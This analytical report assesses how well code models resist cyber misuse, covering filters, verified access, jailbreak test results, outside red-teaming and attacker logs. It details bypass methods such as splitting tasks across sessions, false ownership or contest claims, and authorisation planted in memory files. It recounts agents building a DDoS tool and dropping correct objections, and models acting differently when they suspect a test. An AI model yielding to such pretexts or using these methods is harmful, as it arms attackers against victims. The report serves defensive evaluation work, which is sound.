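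### Filters, account checks and verified access

Fable 5.1 has the same two-stage filter design as Fable 5. To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected prohibited exchanges about cyberattacks and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added new attacks written by automated red teams. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks, reasoning that these make widespread abuse possible.

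The filters also apply a new rule to dual-use work. Anyone can ask Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, but the filters block the same search in a compiled program, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Anthropic reasons that defenders tend to have the source code and attackers often don't. The rule is clever because it depends on the type of file, which the filter can check without relying on what the user says. But it is still rough, because some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs, as Anthropic acknowledges, and attackers can read open-source code as easily as anyone else.

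Filters that check one conversation at a time are weak against decomposition. OpenAI says that its safeguards now make better use of context from several conversations, and that its monitors are given more context for accounts it considers high-risk. This should help against someone who splits a malicious project across several chats, but not across several developers' models. OpenAI doesn't explain how it decides that an account is high-risk, so outsiders can't tell how often it wrongly flags security professionals.

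Anthropic and OpenAI both offer security professionals a way around the filters. In September, Anthropic recommended that security workers apply to its Cyber Verification Program for a more permissive version of Opus 5 if Fable blocked their tasks. By November, it had expanded the programme, and organisations could apply through it for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which uses the stronger Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for flaws and suggest fixes for a person to review, without giving the company direct access to the model. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced security features first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

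Verified access is probably the best available defence against jailbreaks that rely on plausible claims of authority, because it establishes the user's authority outside the prompt. A model's own judgement seems to be a poor substitute. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Its reviewers also found Mythos 5.1 somewhat easier than Mythos 5 to sway with framings that made harmful requests look legitimate, though their example was an academic pretext for extremist writing, not malware.

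Verification confirms who holds an account but doesn't show what a particular request is for. Anyone who steals a verified account also gets its looser safeguards.

### Tests of misuse

The table lists the main published tests of whether Astra and Fable 5.1 resist misuse for cyberattacks. Outside companies ran the tests in the last four rows.

| Test | Model | Added filters | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
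| OpenAI's cyber jailbreak set | GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | Not stated | 91.5% refused |
| The same set | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | Not stated | 59% refused |
| Anthropic's set of harmful exchanges | Fable 5.1 | On | All the categories it means to block | All or nearly all flagged |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5.1 | On | Eight runs, up to 400 calls to the model per session | About as robust as Fable 5 |
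| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | On | Over 6,500 requests, about 74 hours | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | On | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing that could be weaponised |
| Gray Swan, flawed code | Fable 5.1 | On | 24 scenarios | No working exploits |
| Gray Swan, questions in chat | Fable 5.1 | On | 200 questions | Useful information for two |

OpenAI's result is the clearest sign of progress in a model's own refusals. The share of jailbreak attempts that the model did not refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI credits new training techniques, which suggests that it tested the model without its filters. But OpenAI doesn't confirm this in its announcement, or give the number of prompts, the strategies they used or the share of unrefused requests that produced working code. The fuller *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published two days later, covers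 fixed and multi-turn jailbreaks separately.

Anthropic's set of harmful exchanges has the opposite problem, because Fable 5.1's filters flag essentially all of it. Testers can no longer use it to tell whether one version is better than another, or how the filters would handle an attack that isn't in it.

The automated attacker, a language model without safety training that acts as a human red-teamer, is a much harder test. It finds out when the filters have blocked it and can go back and try a different approach. Each task has a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files or stealing data. As in RedCode, a program checks whether the attacker achieved the goal. Fable 5.1 is more capable than Fable 5, and Anthropic describes it as comparably robust.

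On most interfaces, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reads the system card as showing that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on this fallback model. If that is right, the filters kept these attacks from reaching the stronger model but did not stop them.

Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8, because the filters fired consistently in every capability test. But those tests use open requests for exploits. A jailbreak is an attempt to stop the filters from firing, so confidence in the conclusion depends on the results of the attack tests.

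### The same model with different instructions

Anthropic also tests its models without any of these filters, using prompts in seven languages from 16 areas of its usage policy. It runs each model twice. The first time, the model gets no instructions from Anthropic, as when a programmer connects to it directly. The second time, it gets the system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic uses on its claude.ai website. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful response to a harmful request and how often it refused a harmless one:

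| Model | Harmful, no instructions | Harmful, with instructions | False refusals, no instructions | False refusals, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0.00% | 0.34% |

Fable 5.1 is the worst of the four models without instructions and practically tied for best with them. The instructions cut its harmful responses by a factor of 11 and only slightly increase false refusals. A study that tested these models through a direct connection would therefore rank them quite differently from one that used the website.

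However, these rates are weak evidence about malware, because most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 comes from questions about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and violence.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests to coding agents about as often as other recent Claude models. Refusal behavior has changed more in its cheaper models. In cyber-related tests in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

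Refusals that don't last are also still a problem. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1's longer conversations noticed that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The conversations covered many subjects, but both behaviors would help someone building malware a piece at a time.

### What the outside testers achieved

Trajectory Labs' results are the most informative because they show how an attack partly worked. The company's testers had to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws, and they reported 11 possible breaks in Fable 5.1's safeguards. Anthropic read the transcripts and decided that one was permitted work, since the model had found a flaw and fixed it. In the other ten, the testers had used decomposition, asking for pieces that each looked defensive or educational. They never told Fable 5.1 the target or the overall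 aim, and the filters blocked requests that stated the aim.

Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with the help of a second, less capable model. In three, the second model assembled the exploit from general material that Fable 5.1 had written. In the fourth, Fable 5.1 wrote more of the program, and the second model supplied the part that aimed it at the target.

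Anthropic stresses that every success took a lot of manual work, applied to only one task and depended on the second model for the critical steps. It also expects that less capable models could have done about as well unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added almost nothing, but this is an expectation and not a test result. A simple test would be to have the same testers spend the same number of hours on the same tasks with only the weaker model.

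Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained on a wide range of jailbreaks, including some from its public competitions. The attacker got useful information for two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. With only 100 harmful questions, its true success rate on them could still be as high as about 3%. Gray Swan wrote the questions itself, which makes its result more independent than those from Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs. Those two used tasks that Anthropic had already reported on for earlier models, so Anthropic had had a chance to train its filters on previous attacks.

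An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra, on biology rather than code, shows why testers should see a model both with and without its filters. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions that differed only in their safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With the biology filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading screening, although early versions of GPT-6 Astra had refused them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

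Versions with all their production safeguards had refused the task throughout, so a tester who saw only the finished product would have missed that the model itself had largely stopped refusing and that only the filters were blocking the task.

Developers also test their filters against jailbreaks that have already caused trouble. One such technique led the US government to put export controls on Fable 5. When the model returned, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. A high rate is the minimum to expect against a known attack, and up to one attempt in 100 still gets through. An attacker could exploit this by automating the attempts, unless the developer noticed and closed the account.

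### Who pays for the filters

In Anthropic's test without filters or instructions, Fable 5.1 never refused a harmless request, and Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions in its benchmarks. These figures are compatible because Anthropic tested the model alone on sensitive subjects in general, while Vals AI tested the public product in the two areas that the product's filters cover most heavily.

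The same article reports that another testing company, Artificial Analysis, saw Fable 5 pass about 8% of its tasks to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions. Users who don't ask about science may barely notice the filters.

Fable 5.1's filters are more lenient than Fable 5's. Anthropic tested them on real security conversations from its older models, using only those a language model had judged purely defensive, such as fixing known flaws or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable.

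Safeguards can also disrupt work unrelated to security. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's own figures for Terminal-Bench, a test of general command-line work, because the filters interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI similarly warns users that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks that don't appear related to cybersecurity.

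Anthropic's count of false positives also leaves out some refusals that honest users would call false. It includes only refusals of uses that the filters are not intended to block. If a penetration tester with a signed contract asks Fable 5.1 for an exploit, the request will be refused, but the refusal counts as correct because the policy classes that work as high-risk.

### Where developers' interests come in

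Anthropic and OpenAI design most of these tests, run many of them and choose what to publish. Anthropic contracted the outside testers and summarised their findings in its own document. This affects what the results mean, but it doesn't make them false. Both companies publish some unflattering results, such as Fable 5.1's poor performance without instructions.

What counts as a break depends on the developer's policy. Gray Swan's attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws in code and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Fable 5.1's policy permits both, so these responses didn't count as breaks. Some of them might have counted under Fable 5's stricter policy on finding flaws. A model's score can therefore improve after a policy change even if the model is no harder to jailbreak.

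Anthropic also says it has found no "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It rates severity by how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily they could find it. Its example of a critical jailbreak is high on all four, so there could still be jailbreaks that are, for example, powerful but hard to find.

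OpenAI's 91.5% comes from its own set of jailbreaks. If OpenAI chose them partly because they had worked on earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to look worse than its successor. Comparing that figure with Anthropic's results also can't show whether Astra or Fable is safer, because OpenAI counts refusals, whereas Anthropic counts flagged exchanges in one test and completed attacks in another. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which would help describe them but wouldn't by itself mean that the models take the same test.

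Another difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audit of its behaviour, the model's internal activity suggested that it took the situation for a test and let this influence a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how the behaviour changed as a result. The audit didn't test malicious coding, but the same concern applies to tests that do. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, it will refuse more often in tests than in use.

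Independent reviewers often have to work from the same documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, examines how transparent and verifiable the Fable 5 card is and compares it with cards from OpenAI and Google. It aims to assess the reporting, not to evaluate the models directly.

### Open-weight and hosted models

Filters, account checks and verified access all depend on the developer running the model, so a downloaded open-weight model has only its training to protect it.

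Open-weight models are not always worse when judged on that training alone. In MOCHA's 2025 tests, the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-14B refused slightly more of the mixed prompts than either version of Claude 3.5. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 tests on MalwareBench, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful responses less than half as often as its hosted GPT-5. But Zhang and colleagues used commercial services for both models, so GPT-OSS-120B may have had some protection that a downloaded copy would lack.

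Other results favour hosted models. In BLINDSPOT, the hosted GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than the open-weight Mistral Large 3. However, the two models come from different developers and differ in ability, so the gap can't be attributed to open weights.

The larger difference is what an attacker can do after a refusal. On a hosted model, each attempt may leave a record, and the developer can restrict the account, whereas an attacker who downloads a model can try as often as they like without anyone noticing. They can also retrain it to stop refusing, or use a version someone else has retrained, like the uncensored model that wrote the malicious projects for JAWS-Bench. A refusal rate measured with prompts therefore shows how an open-weight model behaves for people who don't modify it, but is weak evidence of how well it would resist a determined attacker.

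Developers also can't repair an open-weight model after release the way Anthropic repaired Fable 5. They can publish a safer version, but the old copies will still work.

Open-weight models also affect how well hosted models resist jailbreaking. Trajectory Labs' testers obtained four exploits, all of which needed a second model to do what Fable 5.1 would not. An attacker could use an open-weight model for this, where no developer can see it. As open-weight models improve, attackers will need fewer pieces from hosted models, and those pieces will look more innocent, which will make them harder for any filter to catch.

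## Records of real misuse

Records of real misuse show which strategies attackers choose. Unlike professional testers, who look for any way past a model's safeguards, a criminal can stop at the first one that works. One unusually detailed source is *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published on 4 August 2026 by Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco.

### Logs that attackers left exposed

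Code agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini log the user's prompts on the computer where they run. Talos studied logs, memory files and generated programs from attackers' computers. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers had exposed these files online by mistake. The files show how the attackers argued with a model and what they did when it refused.

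Talos doesn't disclose how many logs it collected, how many attackers they came from or how often models refused. It rarely names the model used in a particular case, though it says the problem wasn't specific to one model or platform. Readers therefore can't calculate a refusal rate from the study or use it to rank models.

The evidence also varies between cases. Talos recovered the attacker's written instructions to the model from one operation that stole credentials, but no conversation. It did recover conversations from another operation, which mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but they did not show that a model had built or deployed the mining tools.

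### Simple claims and small tasks

Talos saw no sophisticated encoding. Attackers mostly relied on simpler strategies:

- They claimed to own the equipment or network they wanted to attack, and models often accepted this without proof.
- They described the work as a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into practice systems, or as a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws.
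- They split risky work across several sessions and files.
- They wrote a standing authorisation, and sometimes a persona, into files that the agent reads in every session.
- They replaced openly malicious verbs with neutral ones.

Some users make a request seem authorized by claiming to own the target or by calling the work a contest or bug bounty, pretexts like those in ASTRA. In one case, a Chinese-speaking operator kept describing the work as a contest, although the targets appeared to be live services, including surveillance cameras. Over two long sessions, the agent carried out more than 4,200 actions and found recordings that it could play without an account. A genuine contest would not use strangers' cameras, so the targets were good reason to doubt the label.

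Other labels seem to have been true. The owner of one workspace appeared to be a legitimate bug hunter. The workspace listed the systems that a real bug-bounty programme allowed outsiders to test, and the model helped produce more than 40 findings. An attacker could write a similar list, so a careful model would have to check it against the programme's own rules.

A Russian-speaking fraudster used a note in the model's memory as standing authorisation. It presented the user as a security tester and every target as approved, so the fraudster did not have to repeat the claim in each new session. A filter that reads only the latest message would miss the note. But a hosted model can act on the note only if the agent sends it with the message, so a filter that reads the whole input could find it.

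Hephaestus, an automated attack framework, combined decomposition with neutral wording. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* credits Oasis Security with analysing it. The framework divided each campaign among more than a dozen agents, with 15 written playbooks for different stages, and no agent had the full objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected. MOCHA splits a goal within one conversation, so a monitor could read all of it, but to detect Hephaestus, a monitor would have to connect the work of separate agents.

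### A refusal that came too late

One attacker who understood little about programming wanted a tool for distributed denial-of-service attacks, which come from many machines at once. The attacker claimed to be testing the defences of a home network. After some questions about the target, the model wrote the tool.

The real purpose became clear as the attacker asked for repairs. The bots (the machines that send the traffic) were failing to connect, and they turned out to be Android TVs. The attacker also wanted to remove the tool's authentication. The model began to object, probably because so many bots were connecting, and objected more strongly as the conversation went on. The attacker insisted that the devices were virtual machines and that the traffic was only a simulation. By then, the model had supplied the basic tool, and the attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 TVs.

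The model's late objections still hindered the attacker, who couldn't maintain the tool alone and had to keep persuading the model to work on it. They would have hindered a competent programmer much less.

### One claim that reversed an objection

A bulk mailer wanted to find out which email addresses in a collection of tens of millions of records still worked. The mailer planned to send each address a message about a change to a website's privacy policy and treat successful delivery as evidence that the mailbox was active.

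When the mailer asked about the law, the model answered well at first. It distinguished a company's list of its own subscribers from unrelated lists, and pointed out that the people on one list had never signed up to the website. It called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the mailer disputed this on legal grounds, the model conceded a general point but still said the message was deceptive.

The mailer then claimed that the addresses belonged to the website's former users. The model reversed its assessment and concluded that "the ethical question evaporates". The names of the lists referred to other companies and products, but the model suggested that staff had chosen those names for batches of exported data. The mailer had never said this, and elsewhere had described the lists as separate audiences from other sources.

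The model had just been discussing list names that contradicted the claim, which was a reason to doubt it. Verifying the mailer's identity might not have helped, because Talos links the mailer to the website's original operator. The site's history was a better clue, because public accounts from 2009 to 2011 describe it collecting users' address books and sending invitations to people who had never signed up.

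The case is weaker evidence about malware because bulk mail is often legitimate, so a model has more reason to accept an innocent explanation. It does show that a model may drop a correct initial objection even when the user offers no evidence.

### Attackers who met a firm refusal

A Spanish-speaking attacker built an agent with the persona of a criminal hacker and directed it at small apps that run inside the Telegram messaging service. The agent's model objected, and after trying for a long time to persuade it, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work without objecting. In at least one case, the agent copied an app's database, which held over 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency-wallet records, and prepared a withdrawal. The first model's response would rightly count as a refusal on a benchmark, but it only delayed the attack.

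Other refusals were more selective. When apparent novices asked models to test companies' systems, the models often demanded proof of authorisation. One agreed to confirm certain flaws by reading data, but not to create or delete anything. An agent used by an operator working in Brazilian Portuguese refused to run a dangerous exploit against a live website without written permission, and declined to build a form for stealing passwords. But in other conversations, it attacked login systems after the operator made a brief claim to own the site or server.

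Talos concludes that safeguards did little when triggered. Its own examples suggest that this is slightly overstated, but without a count of refusals, readers can't tell by how much.

### How much skill attackers need

Talos also found that attackers' existing skill limited what they gained. Skilled attackers built far more effective systems than novices, who could get tools that technically worked but struggled to improve them. The bulk mailer understood the mail business well but left the programming to the model, and much of the model's work went into fixing problems that its own changes had caused. Throughout the recorded period, the system failed to sign its messages correctly, and Gmail eventually began to limit them.

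Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, concludes almost the opposite, that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. In one case, a single French-speaking hacktivist gained access to at least 14 of 42 targets, which included European political parties and media organisations. Similarly, Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported that a novice had breached 14 companies while the agents did most of the work, though the novice left serious gaps.

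The conclusions differ partly because they are based on different cases. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, which would leave out novices who achieved little. Some of the attackers it described also had relevant training, including a student who had interned at a security company. Talos included several projects that worked badly.

An earlier Anthropic study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse suggests how both conclusions could be partly right. It found that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how they organise AI systems, not in their technical skill. Hephaestus fits this finding because its strength came from dividing the work well. Someone who can't write an exploit may still be good at dividing work, though the novice with the Android TVs apparently wasn't.

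### Reports from developers and the UK government

Anthropic's September report covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, agents carried out or coordinated the attack rather than only answering questions. One group saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions so each session could continue the campaign. This resembles the memory files Talos found. Anthropic says much more about what the attackers did than about how they got past refusals.

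Its section on influence operations is more informative about refusals. One operator used Claude to score a radio station's staff partly on political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator described it in neutral terms and kept the scoring. The same operator asked Claude to name real people as militants and, when Claude refused, switched to claims from anonymous sources. These weren't coding tasks, but the neutral wording resembles the strategy Talos saw in Hephaestus.

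Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models and attributes this to their safeguards. The finding is encouraging, but Fable 5 was available for only part of the period, and attackers may have preferred cheaper models. Any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect would also be missing from its report.

The 832 accounts in the earlier study give a better idea of what attackers want. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560, used AI for offensive tools such as malware. But GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic included only banned accounts for which it had enough detail. The study might therefore leave out a user who asked for malware once and gave up.

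Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on activity in Gemini, break-ins investigated by Google's Mandiant division, and other research. According to the Google Cloud blog, attackers often ask Gemini to play a cybersecurity expert. A group called UNC2814 used invented scenarios of this kind to look for flaws in embedded devices, including TP-Link equipment. This resembles the authority claims in Talos's logs, except that the attacker gives the professional role to the model. It's harder to recognise as a jailbreak because honest programmers also assign expert roles, hoping for better answers.

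OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), adds little about malicious code because its case studies concern scams, the targeting of individuals and influence operations. The accompanying announcement, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), does say that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work.

By November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was warning of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using agent frameworks designed for red-teaming, with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to AI services. The NCSC found these frameworks fast, thorough and cheap, but said they exploited familiar weaknesses and that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

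An attacker with an uncensored open model needs no jailbreak, while one who buys access to a hosted model from an illegal reseller still has to get past the model's refusals and filters. Checks on the account holder may be useless in the second case. Anthropic describes attackers who stole its customers' API keys, the codes that let a program use a model, so that their activity appeared to come from the legitimate customer. Martin's report doesn't give the share of attacks that relied on open models or resellers, so it can't be used to estimate how often attackers still need a jailbreak.

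### What each source can miss

Exposed logs come from careless attackers. More careful ones may use elaborate jailbreaks, or run an open-weight model and need no jailbreak. However, the people behind Hephaestus were capable and chose small tasks and neutral wording over ciphers, which is some evidence that skilled attackers also find simple strategies sufficient.

Successful attempts also leave more text in the logs than failed ones. Suppose 100 attackers each claim to own the system they are targeting. The model refuses 90, who give up after a message or two, and helps the other ten, who work with it for weeks. Nearly all the text in the logs would come from those ten, so the claim would seem to work almost every time even though it failed nine times out of ten. Talos's study can't rule out a milder version of this effect.

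Developers can report only the misuse they detect. Ciphers are probably easier to spot than a project split between several accounts, so developers' reports likely understate how often decomposition works. The reports also don't cover misuse of private copies of open-weight models, which the UK's AI Security Institute says cannot be monitored.

Records of misuse can name the wrong model. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Logs from an attacker who used such a service could make Claude look less or more resistant to jailbreaking than it is.

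Commercial interests may also affect the reports. Developers choose which cases to publish and have reason to emphasise the operations they stopped. Cisco sells security products, and companies that distrust models' built-in safeguards are more likely to buy them.

Still, Talos and Google both describe attackers who presented their work as legitimate security research. Because the two obtained their evidence in different ways, their agreement makes it more likely that such pretexts are common, though both could be missing the same careful attackers.

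### Strategies in the wild and in benchmarks

The table matches the strategies in these records with the closest tests of code models described so far:

| Strategy in real misuse | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Claiming to own the target | ASTRA's professional pretexts |
| Calling the work a contest or bug bounty | ASTRA, and CySecBench's teaching pretext |
| Giving the model an expert role | Role play in MOCHA |
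| Using neutral wording | RMCBench's Level 2, and word replacement in MalwareBench |
| Splitting work across sessions or agents | MOCHA (within one conversation) and MOSAIC-Bench (across work tickets) |
| Putting authorisation in a memory file | None |
| Moving to another model | Trajectory Labs' attacks with a second model |

The benchmark results match the records of real misuse most closely on neutral wording, which lowered refusals in both RMCBench and MalwareBench and apparently worked for the people behind Hephaestus.

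MalwareBench and *RMCBench* match the attacks in Talos's logs less closely. MalwareBench relies heavily on reworded requests, and *RMCBench* on old public templates. A developer could raise a model's scores on both by training it against unusual text and familiar templates, without making it any less likely to accept a user's claim to own a server. An average that gives each published strategy equal weight is therefore a poor estimate of how well a model resists the attackers in those logs.

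Tests with ciphers and elaborate role play are still worth running. Attackers may ignore these methods because a simple claim is enough, but they might adopt them if models started to question such claims. The tests measure how well a model would resist attackers who made that switch.

Properly testing how agents handle false claims of authority would require pairs of tasks. Researchers could give an agent the same request and the same claim of ownership in two workspaces, one where the files support the claim and one where they contradict it. A good agent would help in the first and object in the second. This would test for the mistake that the bulk mailer's model made, and would also penalise a model that refused both requests. A variant could put the claim in a memory file and test whether the agent still questioned it several sessions later.

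To prevent attacks on live websites, developers could rely less on the model's judgement and ask users to prove that they control a site by placing a particular file on it, as companies that issue website security certificates often do. This check would stop many false claims of ownership before an agent began scanning or guessing passwords. It would help much less when a user asks only for a program, because the user can choose the target later.

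## Whether resistance figures can be compared

A model that refuses 60% of malicious requests in one study could still be easier to misuse than a different model that refuses 40% in another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates can be compared only if both estimate the same quantity and each is a valid measurement of it. The same conditions apply to refusal rates.

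They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If more patients survived for two years on a new treatment than survived for three years on the old one, that would not show that the new treatment was better. It is easy to make the same mistake when comparing jailbreak studies, because a success rate depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the prompts represent and the conditions of the attack, such as how many attempts the attacker gets. The second condition concerns the judge, whose verdicts only imperfectly match the researchers' intended definition of success.

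### The audit of thirteen prompt sets

Young and Moody found that the 13 sets in their review differ in content, form and judge. Their sizes aren't comparable either, since RedCode's size is given in test cases and JailbreakBench's in harmful behaviours. MOCHA sorts its prompts into 13 families of malware, CySecBench uses ten types of attack, and several sets have no formal categories. Young and Moody merged these categories into 22 and found that some, such as attacks on firmware or on the software supply chain, barely appear in any set. They didn't average refusal rates across the sets, because they thought the result would be impossible to interpret.

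In MalwareBench, refusal rates vary with the content of the request even when the models, jailbreaks and judges stay the same. On average, its 29 models refused 71% of the jailbroken requests for denial-of-service tools but only 38% of those for tools that steal information. The mean refusal rate is 56.25% when its six categories are weighted equally but 49.65% over all prompts, presumably because information theft accounts for a large share of the prompts. The level of detail also matters, as the 12 models that were also given the requests without jailbreaks refused 67% of the detailed ones and 47% of the rough ones.

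None of the thirteen sets reports how well independent raters agreed on its refusal labels. Young and Moody sort what the sets do instead into three groups:

- For AdvBench and CIRCLE, the creators' own judgement supplies the labels.
- For MCGTest, RedCode and Scam2Prompt, the labels come from the source of the code or from an automatic check, such as a database of scam sites.
- For CySecBench, MOCHA and JAWS-Bench, automated judges score the responses.

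Some of these methods are good. RedCode's scripts, for example, check whether the harm happened, so nobody has to judge whether the agent refused. When labels do depend on judgment, readers need to know how often two careful people would disagree. Otherwise they can't tell whether a difference of a few points comes from the models or from the labelling.

Young and Moody's review overstates the problem in places. Its chart marks MalwareBench as having neither human labels nor a language-model judge, although the review's own description of MalwareBench mentions both. The chart also shows no language-model judge for *RMCBench*, which used GPT-4. The review's narrower finding, that no set reports human agreement that could be used to calibrate a judge, holds for both sets, because people checked the judges' work but neither paper reports how often those people agreed with each other.

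The review is also inconsistent about access. Young and Moody say none of the prompt sets is restricted, but they describe MOCHA's public test prompts as a gated release and say its training prompts are available only on request. In *Code as a Weapon*, they list both MOCHA and MCGTest as gated. This matters for comparisons because developers are less likely to have trained a model on restricted prompts, even by accident. A researcher who relied on the review's summary might overlook the sets that models are least likely to have been trained on.

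### How much the judge changes the result

Li and colleagues had three language models judge the same responses to MalwareBench's jailbroken prompts. These are the refusal rates that each judge gave to six of the 29 models:

| Model | Judged by GPT-4o | Judged by GPT-4o-mini | Judged by Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 76.08% | 79.20% | 76.59% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 75.09% | 83.35% | 72.13% |
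| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.30% | 68.72% | 56.73% |
| CodeGen (350 million parameters) | 42.95% | 81.19% | 39.57% |
| StarCoder (15.5 billion parameters) | 31.93% | 74.15% | 34.40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.00% | 50.09% | 25.54% |
| Average of all 29 | 45.05% | 63.20% | 40.68% |

The choice of judge moves the average by up to 22.5 points, which is more than the difference between many of the models. It also changes their ranking. The tiny CodeGen ranks second of the 29 models, ahead of o1-preview, when GPT-4o-mini is the judge, but eighteenth, 33 points behind o1-preview, when GPT-4o is.

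CodeGen's rate was 38 points higher when GPT-4o-mini was the judge than when GPT-4o was, but o1-preview's was only three points higher. An equal increase for every model would have preserved the ranking. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that use images, makes the general point that a judge's average accuracy matters less than whether its errors vary with what researchers are comparing.

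Li and colleagues checked the judges against 300 responses labelled by three experts. The error rates appear to be shares of all 300 responses, since each judge's two error rates and its consistency figure add up to 100%. GPT-4o-mini wrongly recorded a refusal in 24.67% of responses and missed a real one in 1.33%. GPT-4o made fewer errors overall, and they were more balanced (7.33% and 3.00%). Llama missed real refusals (10.00%) more often than it wrongly recorded them (3.00%).

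These error rates allow a rough correction. Subtracting each judge's false refusals from its average and adding the refusals it missed gives about 41% for GPT-4o, 40% for GPT-4o-mini and 48% for Llama. The judges then differ by eight points instead of 22.5, and the average of all three falls from 50% to 43%. The correction assumes that the 300 responses resemble the rest, and it can't correct the ranking because the errors differ so much between models.

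A good language-model judge with a clear definition can be about as consistent as a person. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 responses to general jailbreaks and agreed on 93.43% of them. Three language models' agreement with each expert ranged from 88.54% to 97.14%, and the best model agreed with each expert more often than the experts agreed with each other. But researchers have to check each judge, and GPT-4o-mini's results on MalwareBench show the risk of choosing a cheap one without checking it.

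Young and Moody are more pessimistic, citing a study by Movva and colleagues in which GPT-4's safety ratings had a correlation of only 0.59 with human ratings. Young and Moody's earlier paper, *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, reports that the median human rater in that study scored 0.51. The low correlation therefore reflects the difficulty of the task more than any particular weakness of GPT-4.

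### Incoherent answers that pass for refusals

CodeGen's score depends on how a judge classifies irrelevant answers. When Li and colleagues asked for a script to tamper with a server's internet address records, CodeGen replied with part of an unrelated function for reading a file. Their rules count such an answer as a response of the lowest quality, level 1 of 4, and not as a refusal. A judge that records a refusal whenever it finds no malicious code would break these rules.

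Something like this probably happened with GPT-4o-mini. Li and colleagues also report an average score for each model, counting a refusal as 0 and scoring any other answer by its quality level. From GPT-4o's figures, the answers that CodeGen did not refuse averaged about 1.1, so nearly all of them were incoherent or irrelevant. o1-preview's averaged about 3.4, close to complete malicious code. Both models have a refusal rate of about 80%, but o1-preview recognised most requests and declined them, while CodeGen mostly couldn't do what was asked. The refusal rate therefore doesn't distinguish safety from incompetence.

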